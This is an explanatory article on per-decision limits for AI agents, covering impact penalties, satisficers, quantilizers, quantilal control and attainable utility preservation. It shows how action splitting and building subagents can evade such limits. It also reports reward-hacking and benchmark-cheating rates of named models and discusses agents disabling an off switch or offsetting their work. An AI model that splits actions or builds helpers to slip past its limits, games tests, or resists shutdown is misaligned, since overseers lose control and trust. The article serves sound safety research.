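# Splitting actions and creating subagents to get around per-decision limits on optimization

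## What a per-decision limit is and how it can be evaded

An AI agent repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. A per-decision limit restricts each choice separately, by capping how much one action may change the world, how far it may stray from normal behaviour, or how dangerous it may look. AI safety researchers have proposed such limits for agents whose goals probably contain mistakes, in the hope that limiting each action will keep the agent from doing anything drastic over time.

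An agent can evade a per-decision limit in two ways. It can reach a large result through many small steps that each satisfy the limit (*action splitting*). It can also build, start or direct another system that itself acts in the world (a *subagent*), and the limit may not apply to that system. The alternative is a *whole-run limit*, which bounds everything the agent does over a task or a period, taken together.

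### Why limit optimization at all

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an agent a measurable substitute, called a *proxy reward*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The office usually gets cleaner as the robot uses more cleaning supplies, but if the designer rewards it for using supplies, it can score just as well by pouring bleach down the drain as by mopping. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that was good for monitoring a process stops being reliable once someone makes it the target. The resulting behaviour is usually called *reward hacking*, and it tends to get worse the harder an agent optimizes the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between proxy and true reward grew predictably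 with the strength of optimization.

An agent can also be wrong about what its actions will do. Many robot planners use a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts where a sequence of actions will lead, and search for the sequence with the best predicted outcome. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) took a common planner of this type and executed its plan after every round of search. In each round, the planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and centres the next round's draw on those. When the task was to steer through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds. Success fell to 39% by round 30, although the predicted cost had kept falling, and to 28% by round 60. A sequence can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the model's prediction is wrong, and a longer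 search finds more of these wrong predictions.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, put this into a formula. Write the predicted cost of an action sequence *a* as its real cost plus an error:

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

Suppose the planner picks whichever of N candidates looks best, that the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed with spread σ, and that the candidates differ little in reality. Then the winner looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, because the candidate that looks best is mostly the one that was most overestimated. The number of candidates matters less than the size of the errors, since going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the overestimate by only 1.4, while doubling σ doubles it. When σ is small, a bigger search does find better plans.

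So searching harder does not always make plans worse. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but in the other six the loss was at most 8%. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) predicts that planners will systematically exploit their models' optimistic errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) did not quite find this. Every planner in that study overestimated its reward by nearly the same amount. The main planner, which combines gradient-based optimization with sampling, showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did, though the purely gradient-based version was the most optimistic at the two longer planning horizons.

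Results for language-model agents are also mixed when the proxy is a test score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The cheating made the measurement close to useless. The Decoder reports that the length of software task the model could handle was either 11 or 270 hours, depending on METR's counting method. Rates of cheating vary widely among newer models. The security company Gray Swan measured reward hacking at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash over 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes a separate benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, where rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.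 Some developers have evidently greatly reduced the rate, but nobody has shown that it stays low when an agent searches much harder.

A limit on optimization is a safeguard against errors that the designers have not found. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates the intended behaviour with a system that is given the task of painting one car pink, does so, and stops, without pursuing tiny further improvements in its score. However, an agent can also optimize against the limit itself. The same article notes that an agent could keep its impact low and still try as hard as possible to drive the measured impact to zero, which would tend to break an impact formula with even a subtle flaw.

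### Steps, policies and doing nothing

A *step* is one round of choosing and acting. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. It can include probabilities, as in "if the bin is full, empty it; if it is half full, empty it one time in three". A *base policy* is a policy that people already trust, such as an imitation of how human staff do the job. The *no-op*, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing.

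The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a 90% chance of 10 points and a 10% chance of none has an expected value of 9. An agent has to calculate this from its own model of the world. It also relies on that model to stay within a limit, because before it acts it can only bound its *predicted* impact or *predicted* risk. If the model is wrong about the reward, it may also be wrong about the danger.

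Doing nothing (a "no-op") is not always safe. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop, and *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that would crash if it did nothing on a bend. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the no-op as the point of comparison with a base policy that is known to be safe but not especially good, and letting the agent improve from there.

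### Three things a limit can bound

One candidate is impact, measured as the distance from a *baseline* situation. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) stresses that a designer can choose the baseline and the distance measure separately. The baseline might be the world as it was at the start, the world as it would be had the agent never acted, or what would follow if the agent did nothing at this one step. The third option, the *stepwise inaction baseline*, makes an impact rule a per-decision one, because the effects of the agent's earlier actions appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), an impact measure based on how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, uses this baseline.

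A per-decision limit can also restrict how far the agent departs from a base policy. This kind of limit is based on how unusual a choice is and doesn't require measuring its harm. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base policy's choices instead of taking the single best. Other schemes let the agent choose freely as long as its action probabilities stay within some distance of the base policy's, commonly measured by KL divergence.

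The remaining candidate is estimated risk. Amodei and colleagues imagine their cleaning robot trying out mopping techniques and putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A risk limit would have the robot estimate the chance of serious harm from each move and refuse any move above a threshold, say 1%. That is strict for one move, but over 100 moves that each carry an independent 1% chance, the probability of serious harm at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This can happen without any attempt at evasion, because the threshold limits the risk of each move rather than the total risk, which is what people care about.

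### Splitting the work and handing it over

Banks have long faced both kinds of evasion. A bank in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. If that rule applied to each deposit separately, someone with $12,000 could avoid a report by action splitting, depositing $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon. He could also deposit half himself and send his brother-in-law, as a subagent, to deposit the rest.

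The actual rule covers this. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the continuously updated online federal regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of these reports, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 and later the same day $6,000, which the bank must count as $11,000. Adding up the day's deposits deals with splitting, and the words "on behalf of" deal with helpers. Someone could still stay under the daily limit by spreading deposits over a week, so the Code of Federal Regulations separately defines "structuring" to cover transactions on one or more days, alone or with other people, for the purpose of evading the report. Even for cash, which is easy to count, the regulators needed a total, a period, a clause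 about helpers and a test of intent.

An AI agent can split actions without intending to evade a limit. Tian and colleagues tried to fix their planner's failures by keeping every action inside the range that occurred in the training data. On the door task, this cut the share of problems that the planner had solved earlier but failed with its final plan from 52% to 37%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. Nearly all the actions there were already within range, and the planner had combined them into a sequence that the model mispredicted, which no limit on individual actions can rule out.

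Subagents raise the separate problem of whose actions the rule covers. Arbital's article compares the case to a clever but lazy person who builds a machine to do the work because that takes less effort. A rule that measures only the agent's own effort would count this as mild, even if the machine optimizes without any restraint. Impact penalties can fail in a similar way. Some depend on what this particular agent could do next, and under the stepwise baseline the penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that once the agent has built a helper, it can do nothing (∅) forever and the penalty will stay at zero whatever the helper does, so only building the helper can be penalized.

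### One change of 10, in 100 steps

How much an agent gains by splitting an action depends on how the rule combines the steps. For example, an agent that wants to change a quantity by 10 can do so in one step or in 100 equal steps of 0.1.

| Rule | One step of 10 | 100 steps of 0.1 | What splitting gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.5 on each step | breaks the cap | within the cap | everything: the cap never binds |
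| Penalty on the sum of absolute changes | 10 | 10 | nothing |
| Penalty on the sum of squared changes | 100 | 1 | a penalty 100 times smaller |
| Penalty on the largest single step | 10 | 0.1 | a penalty 100 times smaller |

The cap does slow the agent down, since it now needs at least 20 steps, but it puts no ceiling on the total. The squares look severe because they make one big jump so expensive, and for the same reason they make small steps almost free. In general, if an agent divides a change D into n equal steps and the rule adds up the p-th powers of the steps, the penalty comes to

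n × (D/n)^p = D^p × n^(1−p)

As n grows, this shrinks towards zero if p is above 1, stays the same if p is 1, and grows if p is below 1. For example, when p is 1/2, adding up the square roots gives 3.2 for the single jump and 31.6 for the hundred steps, so the agent would do better to jump.

AUP, which Alexander Turner introduced in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), penalizes the absolute size of changes. By the triangle inequality, |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y|, so splitting an action into smaller ones can raise the total penalty or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Turner penalizes each action separately so that the agent cannot cancel an earlier penalty by undoing something later. A change of +5 followed by −5 has no net effect but still incurs a penalty of 10.

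Even a penalty that splitting cannot lower will stop the agent only if it outweighs the benefit of the change. Suppose the change is worth 50 to the agent, in the same units as the penalty. Under the sum of squares, the agent rejects the single jump, which has a penalty of 100, but takes the hundred small steps, which have a total penalty of 1. Under the absolute sum, the penalty is 10 either way, so the agent goes ahead. To stop it, the designer has to raise the penalty or set a budget for the whole run. With a budget of 5, the agent can take only 50 of its small steps. Amodei and colleagues similarly thought a designer might have to cap the total reward rather than the reward per timestep. A budget will also stop an agent whose many small changes were harmless.

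All four rules count only the changes that the agent makes with its own steps. Suppose the agent uses a single step of 0.1 to start a helper, and the helper makes the remaining 9.9. The cap does not block this, the absolute sum is 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.01 and the largest step is 0.1. Splitting alone did not reduce the absolute sum, but using a helper reduces it by a factor of 100. To count the helper's 9.9, the designer has to add some equivalent of the bank's "on behalf of", which requires a way to tell which later events are the agent's doing.

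## Satisficers and quantilizers, 2011 to 2018

Letting an agent stop at "good enough" is a simple way to make it optimize less. A *maximizer* looks for the plan with the highest expected value, whereas a *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a threshold. If the score counts paperclips and the threshold is 9, a satisficer can accept a plan with a 90% chance of making ten paperclips. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer can meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, and that designers should therefore assume the two are equally likely to be dangerous.

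### What the threshold applies to

A designer could put the threshold on the outcome instead of the expected value. On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an agent whose score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting a second car adds nothing to this score. But the agent is still a maximizer, so it ranks a 0.9999 chance of at least one pink car above a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars even slightly raises the chance that at least one car is pink, that is the agent's best plan.

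An agent with a threshold on expected value can settle for a 95% chance of a pink car, with no reason to pursue the remaining 5%. However, a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that such an agent could also accept strange gambles. For example, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which passes a threshold of 9. An agent that counted at most nine paperclips in any outcome would value the same gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and reject it. Armstrong's argument is about agents with the threshold on expected value.

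### Does a satisficer prefer to build a maximizer?

The argument starts from an inequality. Write U for the score and E for its expected value:

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So a maximizer does at least as well as a satisficer in the same position, unless other agents punish it for being a maximizer. Suppose a satisficer has found an acceptable but complicated plan. It could carry out the plan itself, or rewrite itself as a maximizer that would carry out that plan or a better one. The rewrite may be less work for an agent that can easily modify itself.

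This shows that the rewrite is acceptable whenever the original plan was, but not that the satisficer prefers it. With a threshold of 9, plans worth 9.1 and 9,000 are equally acceptable, and Armstrong agreed in the comments that an agent with two acceptable options would be indifferent and need some sort of tie-breaker. The definition of a satisficer doesn't include one. Armstrong later wrote another LessWrong post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, which the forum's *Satisficer* index page dates to March 2015.

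The danger therefore depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. An agent that takes the easiest one will build a maximizer whenever that is the easiest way to reach the threshold. Choosing at random is safer, but how much safer depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, ten of which build a maximizer. If all ten reach the threshold along with 390 ordinary plans, the agent builds a maximizer with a probability of 10/400, or 2.5%. If the designer raises the threshold until only ten ordinary plans reach it, the probability rises to 50%. At a still higher threshold, the only plans left may be those that build a maximizer.

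Arbital calls satisficing *reflectively consistent*, because a satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but not *reflectively stable*, because it can also approve of building a maximizer. A satisficer could start maximizing even without a complete rewrite, because an agent's reasoning has many steps where taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one, and a satisficer has no objection to taking the highest-ranked one.

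A satisficer can strictly prefer to become a maximizer. A commenter called BruceyB described Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, who appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine paperclips or refuse them and get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected value before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which would raise her expected value to 9 and meet her threshold.

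Sally has this problem because she applies her threshold to each decision separately. If she could choose a whole policy before the toss and stick to it, "refuse the nine" would already be worth 9, and she wouldn't need to rewrite anything. She would then act like a maximizer, but only because no other policy reaches her threshold. If several policies reached it, her tie-breaker would still choose among them.

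An agent that can't edit its own code might build a maximizer as a separate machine. Another commenter thought this was the real problem with satisficers, because building a machine that gathers resources is often a simple way to meet the threshold, and the machine may keep going after the satisficer has finished. A third noted that the machine needn't be a maximizer, since a self-copying paperclip factory with almost no intelligence could do enormous damage.

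The obvious repairs create new problems. A designer might require that the agent's expected score never later drop below the threshold. Armstrong replied that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new evidence could lower its expected score. Another suggestion was to reward the agent only while the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. The agent would then have a reason not to build a paperclip maximizer, which would overshoot that range, but it would itself be maximizing a different score.

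### The quantilizer

A threshold specifies how good a plan must be but doesn't limit how hard the agent may search for one. If only one plan in a million reaches the threshold, even a satisficer that chooses at random among those that do is applying one-in-a-million selection. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed fixing the amount of selection instead. Her *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score and keeps the best-scoring ones until their probabilities under the base policy add up to a fraction q. It then draws one of these actions at random in proportion to those probabilities.

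For example, take the cleaning robot that earns its proxy reward by using up supplies, and suppose that human cleaners very occasionally pour supplies down the drain. With made-up numbers, different values of q give the following probabilities:

| Action | Proxy score | Base policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the desks | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mop | 6 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
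| Mop and scrub | 8 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0 |
| Pour supplies down the drain | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Average proxy score | | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 10 |

At q = 0.1 the robot nearly always does a thorough job. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the average score by only about 0.2, while the robot becomes ten times as likely to waste the supplies. At q = 0.001 wasting the supplies makes up the entire top fraction, so the quantilizer behaves like a maximizer.

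The safety guarantee follows from the sampling rule. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and p(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action in the top fraction has p(a) = γ(a)/q, an action on the boundary has somewhat less, and every other action has zero. So p(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

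The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's, which MIRI notes is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The designer doesn't have to know what the cost is, only that it is never negative and that the base policy keeps its average low. If costs could be negative, a benefit could offset a harm in the base policy's average, and the quantilizer might drop the benefit and keep the harm.

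Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score with the same guarantee. Ryan Carey restates the argument in *When to use quantilization* (2019). Suppose a designer won't let any action become more than t times as likely as under the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 1/t then gets the highest possible expected score. It raises the probability of the highest-scoring action to t times its base value, does the same for the next-highest, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1.

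The cap on each action is also necessary if the designer knows nothing about where the costs lie. If an agent made some action more than t times as likely, the entire cost might fall on that action, and the guarantee would fail. Arbital describes this as a game against an adversary who can make any outcome terrible, provided that the base policy's expected loss stays small. The adversary can make a common outcome only slightly worse but a rare one extremely bad, so the agent does well to spread its choices over many fairly good outcomes.

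A quantilizer is easy to approximate for a single choice. A designer can draw ten actions from a model of human behaviour and use the one with the best score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so it is at most ten times as likely as it was under the model. But LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the cap on how likely an action can become also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If people would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001, which makes an action at most 1,000 times as likely, will find it at most one time in a million.

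### A harm that takes six steps

Now suppose the quantilizer makes a series of choices instead of one, applying the same q to each, and that some harm occurs only if it makes one particular choice at each of six steps. The base policy makes each of these choices with probability 0.05, independently of the others, so it causes the harm with probability 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer can make each of the six choices with a probability of up to 0.5, so its probability of causing the harm can reach 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Each step stays within its limit of a factor of 10, but together the steps can raise the probability of the harm by a factor of a million. In general, n quantilized steps can multiply the probability of a given sequence by up to (1/q)ⁿ, though the probability cannot exceed 1.

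The probability rises this far only if the proxy reward puts the harmful choice in the top tenth at all six steps. If the choice falls outside the top tenth at even one step, the quantilizer never selects it at that step and the harm never occurs. The danger is therefore greatest for harms that the proxy rewards at every step, which are also the harms the designer wanted to limit.

The agent can instead quantilize once, over complete policies, which are fixed rules for what to do in every situation. If the base policy makes random choices, settling all of them in advance gives one such rule, so the base policy defines a distribution over rules. The agent ranks these rules by expected score, draws one from the top tenth, and follows it to the end. The harm is then at most ten times as likely as under the base policy, or about 1.6 in ten million, however many steps the harm takes.

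To get the same guarantee by quantilizing each step, the designer needs (1/q)⁶ = 10, so q has to be about 0.68. The agent would then discard only the worst 32% of actions at each step. For a 100-step task, q would have to be about 0.977.

How much this reduces performance depends on the task. Suppose the scores at the six steps are independent and normally distributed under the base policy, and the total score is their sum. The table gives the average improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of a single step's score.

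| Rule | Improvement | Largest possible rise in the probability of a six-step harm |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% at each step | 10.5 | 1,000,000 times |
| Top 68% at each step | 3.1 | 10 times |
| Top 10% of complete policies | 4.3 | 10 times |

Quantilizing complete policies scores higher than quantilizing each step with the same guarantee, because the agent can make up for a mediocre step with an excellent one elsewhere. Both methods score far below choosing from the top 10% at each step, but much of the performance of an agent that does this comes from the extra selection that makes it dangerous. That selection can also make a beneficial plan that needs six unusual choices up to a million times as likely, compared with at most ten times under the other two methods.

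The agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes a single quantilized choice for nearly its whole run. It receives rewards that are wrong in some states, where a *state* is a complete description of the situation. It wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward was above a cutoff, goes there and stays. If 20 states are above the cutoff and at most two of them have false rewards, the agent has at most a 10% chance of settling in a state with a false reward. The paper proves that the agent's average loss over time gets close to zero when only a small fraction of states have corrupt rewards.

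The paper compares this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast when its inputs are in random order, though they may not be. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent can reach every state by wandering and, in the simple version of the design, can remain in any state it likes. The initial exploration is also unrestricted, so if merely visiting some state did permanent damage, the agent would do it before quantilizing anything.

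### When the factor does not multiply

Quantilizing each step is sometimes fine. Suppose that the total cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each step, and that no choice affects the situation or the costs at later steps. The guarantee then applies to each cost individually, and adding up the six inequalities gives

expected total cost ≤ (1/q) × expected total cost under the base policy

If a robot packs six parcels and damages each with probability 0.05 under the base policy, it damages 0.3 parcels on average. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 can raise each probability to 0.5 and the average to 3, which is ten times as many. In a longer run, both the base policy and the quantilizer damage more parcels, but the ratio remains 10.

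Being able to add up the costs of individual steps isn't enough. In the six-step harm above, someone could assign the whole cost to the sixth step and zero to the other five, and the costs would still add up to the total. But the cost of the sixth choice would depend on the first five, so the quantilizer would reach the sixth step in a dangerous situation far more often than the base policy does. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. A trading agent that quantilizes each day's trades can have the same problem, because Monday's trades often change how much damage Tuesday's can do.

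### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to tasks in which earlier choices affect later ones. She uses a finite *Markov decision process*, which has a fixed list of states and actions and known probabilities for where each action leads from each state. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, non-negative penalty P(s). The designer assumes that the base policy's average penalty is at most 1. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest average of R − ηP under the worst possible penalty, where η sets how much the penalty matters.

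Kosoy's main result turns this into a comparison of how two policies spend their time. Write Z_π(s) for the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, counting later moments for less than earlier ones. (Researchers call these shares the *occupancy measure*.) Write Z_σ(s) for the base policy's share. The best policy is the one that maximizes

average reward under π − η × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

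The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state that the agent has made more common by the largest factor. If the agent spends ten times as much of its time in that state as the base policy does, the penalty is 10η.

In the six-step example, the base policy enters the harmful state in about 1.6 of every 100 million runs, while the step-by-step quantilizer enters it in up to 1.6% of runs. The ratio is a million, so the penalty is 1,000,000η. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.01, the penalty is 10,000, which no possible reward could offset. The formula penalizes the accumulated departure from the base policy, so it limits optimization over the whole run even though the agent still acts one step at a time.

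The guarantee also holds over long runs. Following the base policy gives a ratio of 1 in every state and guarantees the base policy's average reward minus η, so the best policy can guarantee at least as much. Kosoy showed that when the base policy stays the same, the guaranteed value approaches a fixed number as the agent gives increasing weight to the distant future.

This kind of control isn't much harder to compute than ordinary optimization. If future rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each step, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and a computer can find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The policy may need to choose at random, which an ordinary maximizer never needs to do. Sampling from the top fraction no longer works, because the available actions limit how the agent can divide its time among the states.

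The unknown penalty applies to individual states, so the formula can't account for harm that comes from the order of events unless the states record that order. Suppose a cleaning robot's state records which bottle it is holding but not what is already on the floor. Under a policy that always uses ammonia straight after bleach, the robot could hold each bottle for exactly as long as under the base policy. Every ratio would be 1, even though the robot would fill the room with toxic gas. The designer could add the contents of the floor to the state, but only if they anticipated the need. Kosoy left initially unknown and partly observable environments to later work.

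### Quantilizers that build optimizers

Building a maximizer is one acceptable plan for a satisficer, and nothing in the satisficer's definition limits how likely it is to choose that plan. If a quantilizer's base policy builds a maximizer with probability b, the quantilizer does so with probability at most b/q. For example, if the base policy is modeled on people who would build a maximizer one time in a million, and q is 0.01, the quantilizer builds one at most one time in 10,000.

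The limit covers everything the maximizer does, because its actions are consequences of the choice to build it. This avoids the problem of the helper that makes a change of 9.9 after a single step of 0.1. No one has to work out which later events the agent caused, as long as the base policy's expected cost includes all the damage such a helper would do.

MIRI says that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if it counts this as "bizarre". That is true only if b, the base probability of building a maximizer, is much smaller than q, the top fraction of actions the quantilizer samples from. A capable maximizer of the proxy reward would probably score higher than any ordinary plan, so building one would rank at the top and its probability would rise to b/q. If b and q were both 0.01, the quantilizer would build a maximizer every time. Quantilizing step by step also brings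 back the earlier problem, because the increases in probability multiply. If a maximizer takes six stages to build, and people would take each stage with a probability of 0.05, an agent with q = 0.1 could finish it 1.6% of the time.

How often a base policy builds optimizers depends on where the policy comes from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, in which every option has the same probability. This base contains no information about which options are normal, so if most high-scoring options involve gaining power, most of the quantilizer's choices will too.

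A base policy that picks computer programs at random may be worse. A particular program that takes n bits to write has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If "search for the best plan and carry it out" takes 50 bits, and spelling out a good ordinary plan takes 500, the search program is 2⁴⁵⁰ times as likely. Nearly all the programs that do well at the task would then be optimizers.

Human behaviour makes a better base policy, but nobody can write it down explicitly. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on people's actions and sampling from it. Rewriting oneself as a maximizer would be practically absent from the data, because people don't do it. But people write optimization software, and some try to build powerful AI systems, so the data could well include creating a successor.

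Suppose a quantilizer can build another agent, and that people are equally likely to build a quantilizer and a maximizer. It has no reason to prefer building the quantilizer. If both options are in the top fraction, it chooses them equally often, and if only one is, that option is the maximizer, because it scores higher. Arbital suggests that building a second agent could count as mild optimization if that agent is equally mild, but never if it optimizes hard. Ordinary quantilization doesn't make this distinction, because it considers only how well an action scores and how common it is.

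If the base policy's expected cost really is low, however, it can't often build dangerous maximizers, because each one would add a large cost to the average. The guarantee then holds whatever the agent builds, but the designer has to know that the base policy is that safe. To keep the risk of catastrophe to at most 1% with q = 0.01, the designer needs a base policy whose own risk is at most 1 in 10,000. By a standard rule of thumb, n trials without a catastrophe give about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, so the designer would need around 30,000 such trials, any of which could itself cause a catastrophe.

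A learned model of human behaviour adds errors of its own. If it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action no person would ever take, the error would hardly matter in a system that only imitated people, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take that action one time in ten, a hundred times as often.

A later proposal would draw simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and familiar ways of acting, and have the agent assume that anything outside them could turn out very badly. The agent could then reject building a helper because of the situations it would lead to, even if people often build such helpers. But if the agent has to avoid unfamiliar situations regardless of who causes them, it also has an incentive to stop people from causing them.

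## Impact penalties charged step by step, 2018 to 2019

Impact penalties can create the same incentive to interfere with people. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In their simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while an agent walks to a goal. The agent has two equally short routes, one of which takes the dish off the belt. When the penalty measured change since the start, the agent removed the dish under two of the three distance measures, because the customer would otherwise have eaten the sushi, an irreversible change.

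### Relative reachability

Some irreversible changes are part of the job. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban on irreversible actions would rule out omelettes, however much people wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step instead:

task reward − β × distance between the current state and the baseline state

With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs for an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

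Their distance measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options that the agent has lost. Write reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, the designer can make it shrink with the number of steps needed. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline,

d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

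Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four possible states. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, an agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4.

A simpler measure is based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 as soon as the agent breaks the first vase, so the agent can break the second without increasing the penalty. In a test where an agent had to push a box out of its way, the simpler measure failed with every baseline. The agent couldn't exactly restore the original state after any push, so it had no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. Relative reachability passed with every baseline.

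### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies them as a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, which the agent isn't trying to maximize. Turner announced a simplified version in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* at the end of 2018. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined the penalty for taking action a in state s as

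Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary rewards R. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect under R if it took action a now and then did whatever was best for R. Q_R(s, ∅) is the same quantity if it does nothing now.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* has a small example from the earlier version. An agent wants to paint a square and can do so by knocking over a bucket. It can also walk into a closet through a one-way door. The four equally weighted auxiliary goals are having the square painted, having it unpainted, being in the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes one of these goals unattainable, for a penalty of 1/4. Entering the closet makes two unattainable, since the agent can no longer get out or reach the paint, for a penalty of 1/2. The agent here subtracts twice the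 penalty from its score. Painting is then worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, doing nothing is worth 0 and entering the closet is worth −1, so the agent paints the square and stops.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it disables the switch, it will be far better able to pursue almost any goal than if it does nothing. A rule that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for this. However, Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can interfere with changes people want.

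The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to a correlation between an agent's abilities to achieve different goals, since being stuck or switched off is bad for nearly every goal.

To give the penalty a unit, the 2019 paper also divides it by a scale, then multiplies the result by a strictness setting λ. In the experiments, the scale was the sum of Q_R(s, ∅) over the auxiliary rewards. Ending an episode at the goal reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is 1 before multiplying by λ. The goal is worth 1 point, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

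### Why each action has its own penalty

Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted (the *inaction baseline*) solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it gives the agent an incentive to do its task and then undo the benefit (*offsetting*).

In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The vase would have broken, so it counts as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 point per step. An agent that rescues the vase at the start of a 20-step run loses nearly 20 points by the end. If it puts the vase back on the belt straight away, it keeps the 50 points and loses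 only two or three. In the experiment, agents with this baseline did put the vase back under most of the penalties.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* penalizes the agent once, when it rescues the vase and gets the reward. The next comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe, so leaving it alone adds no penalty.

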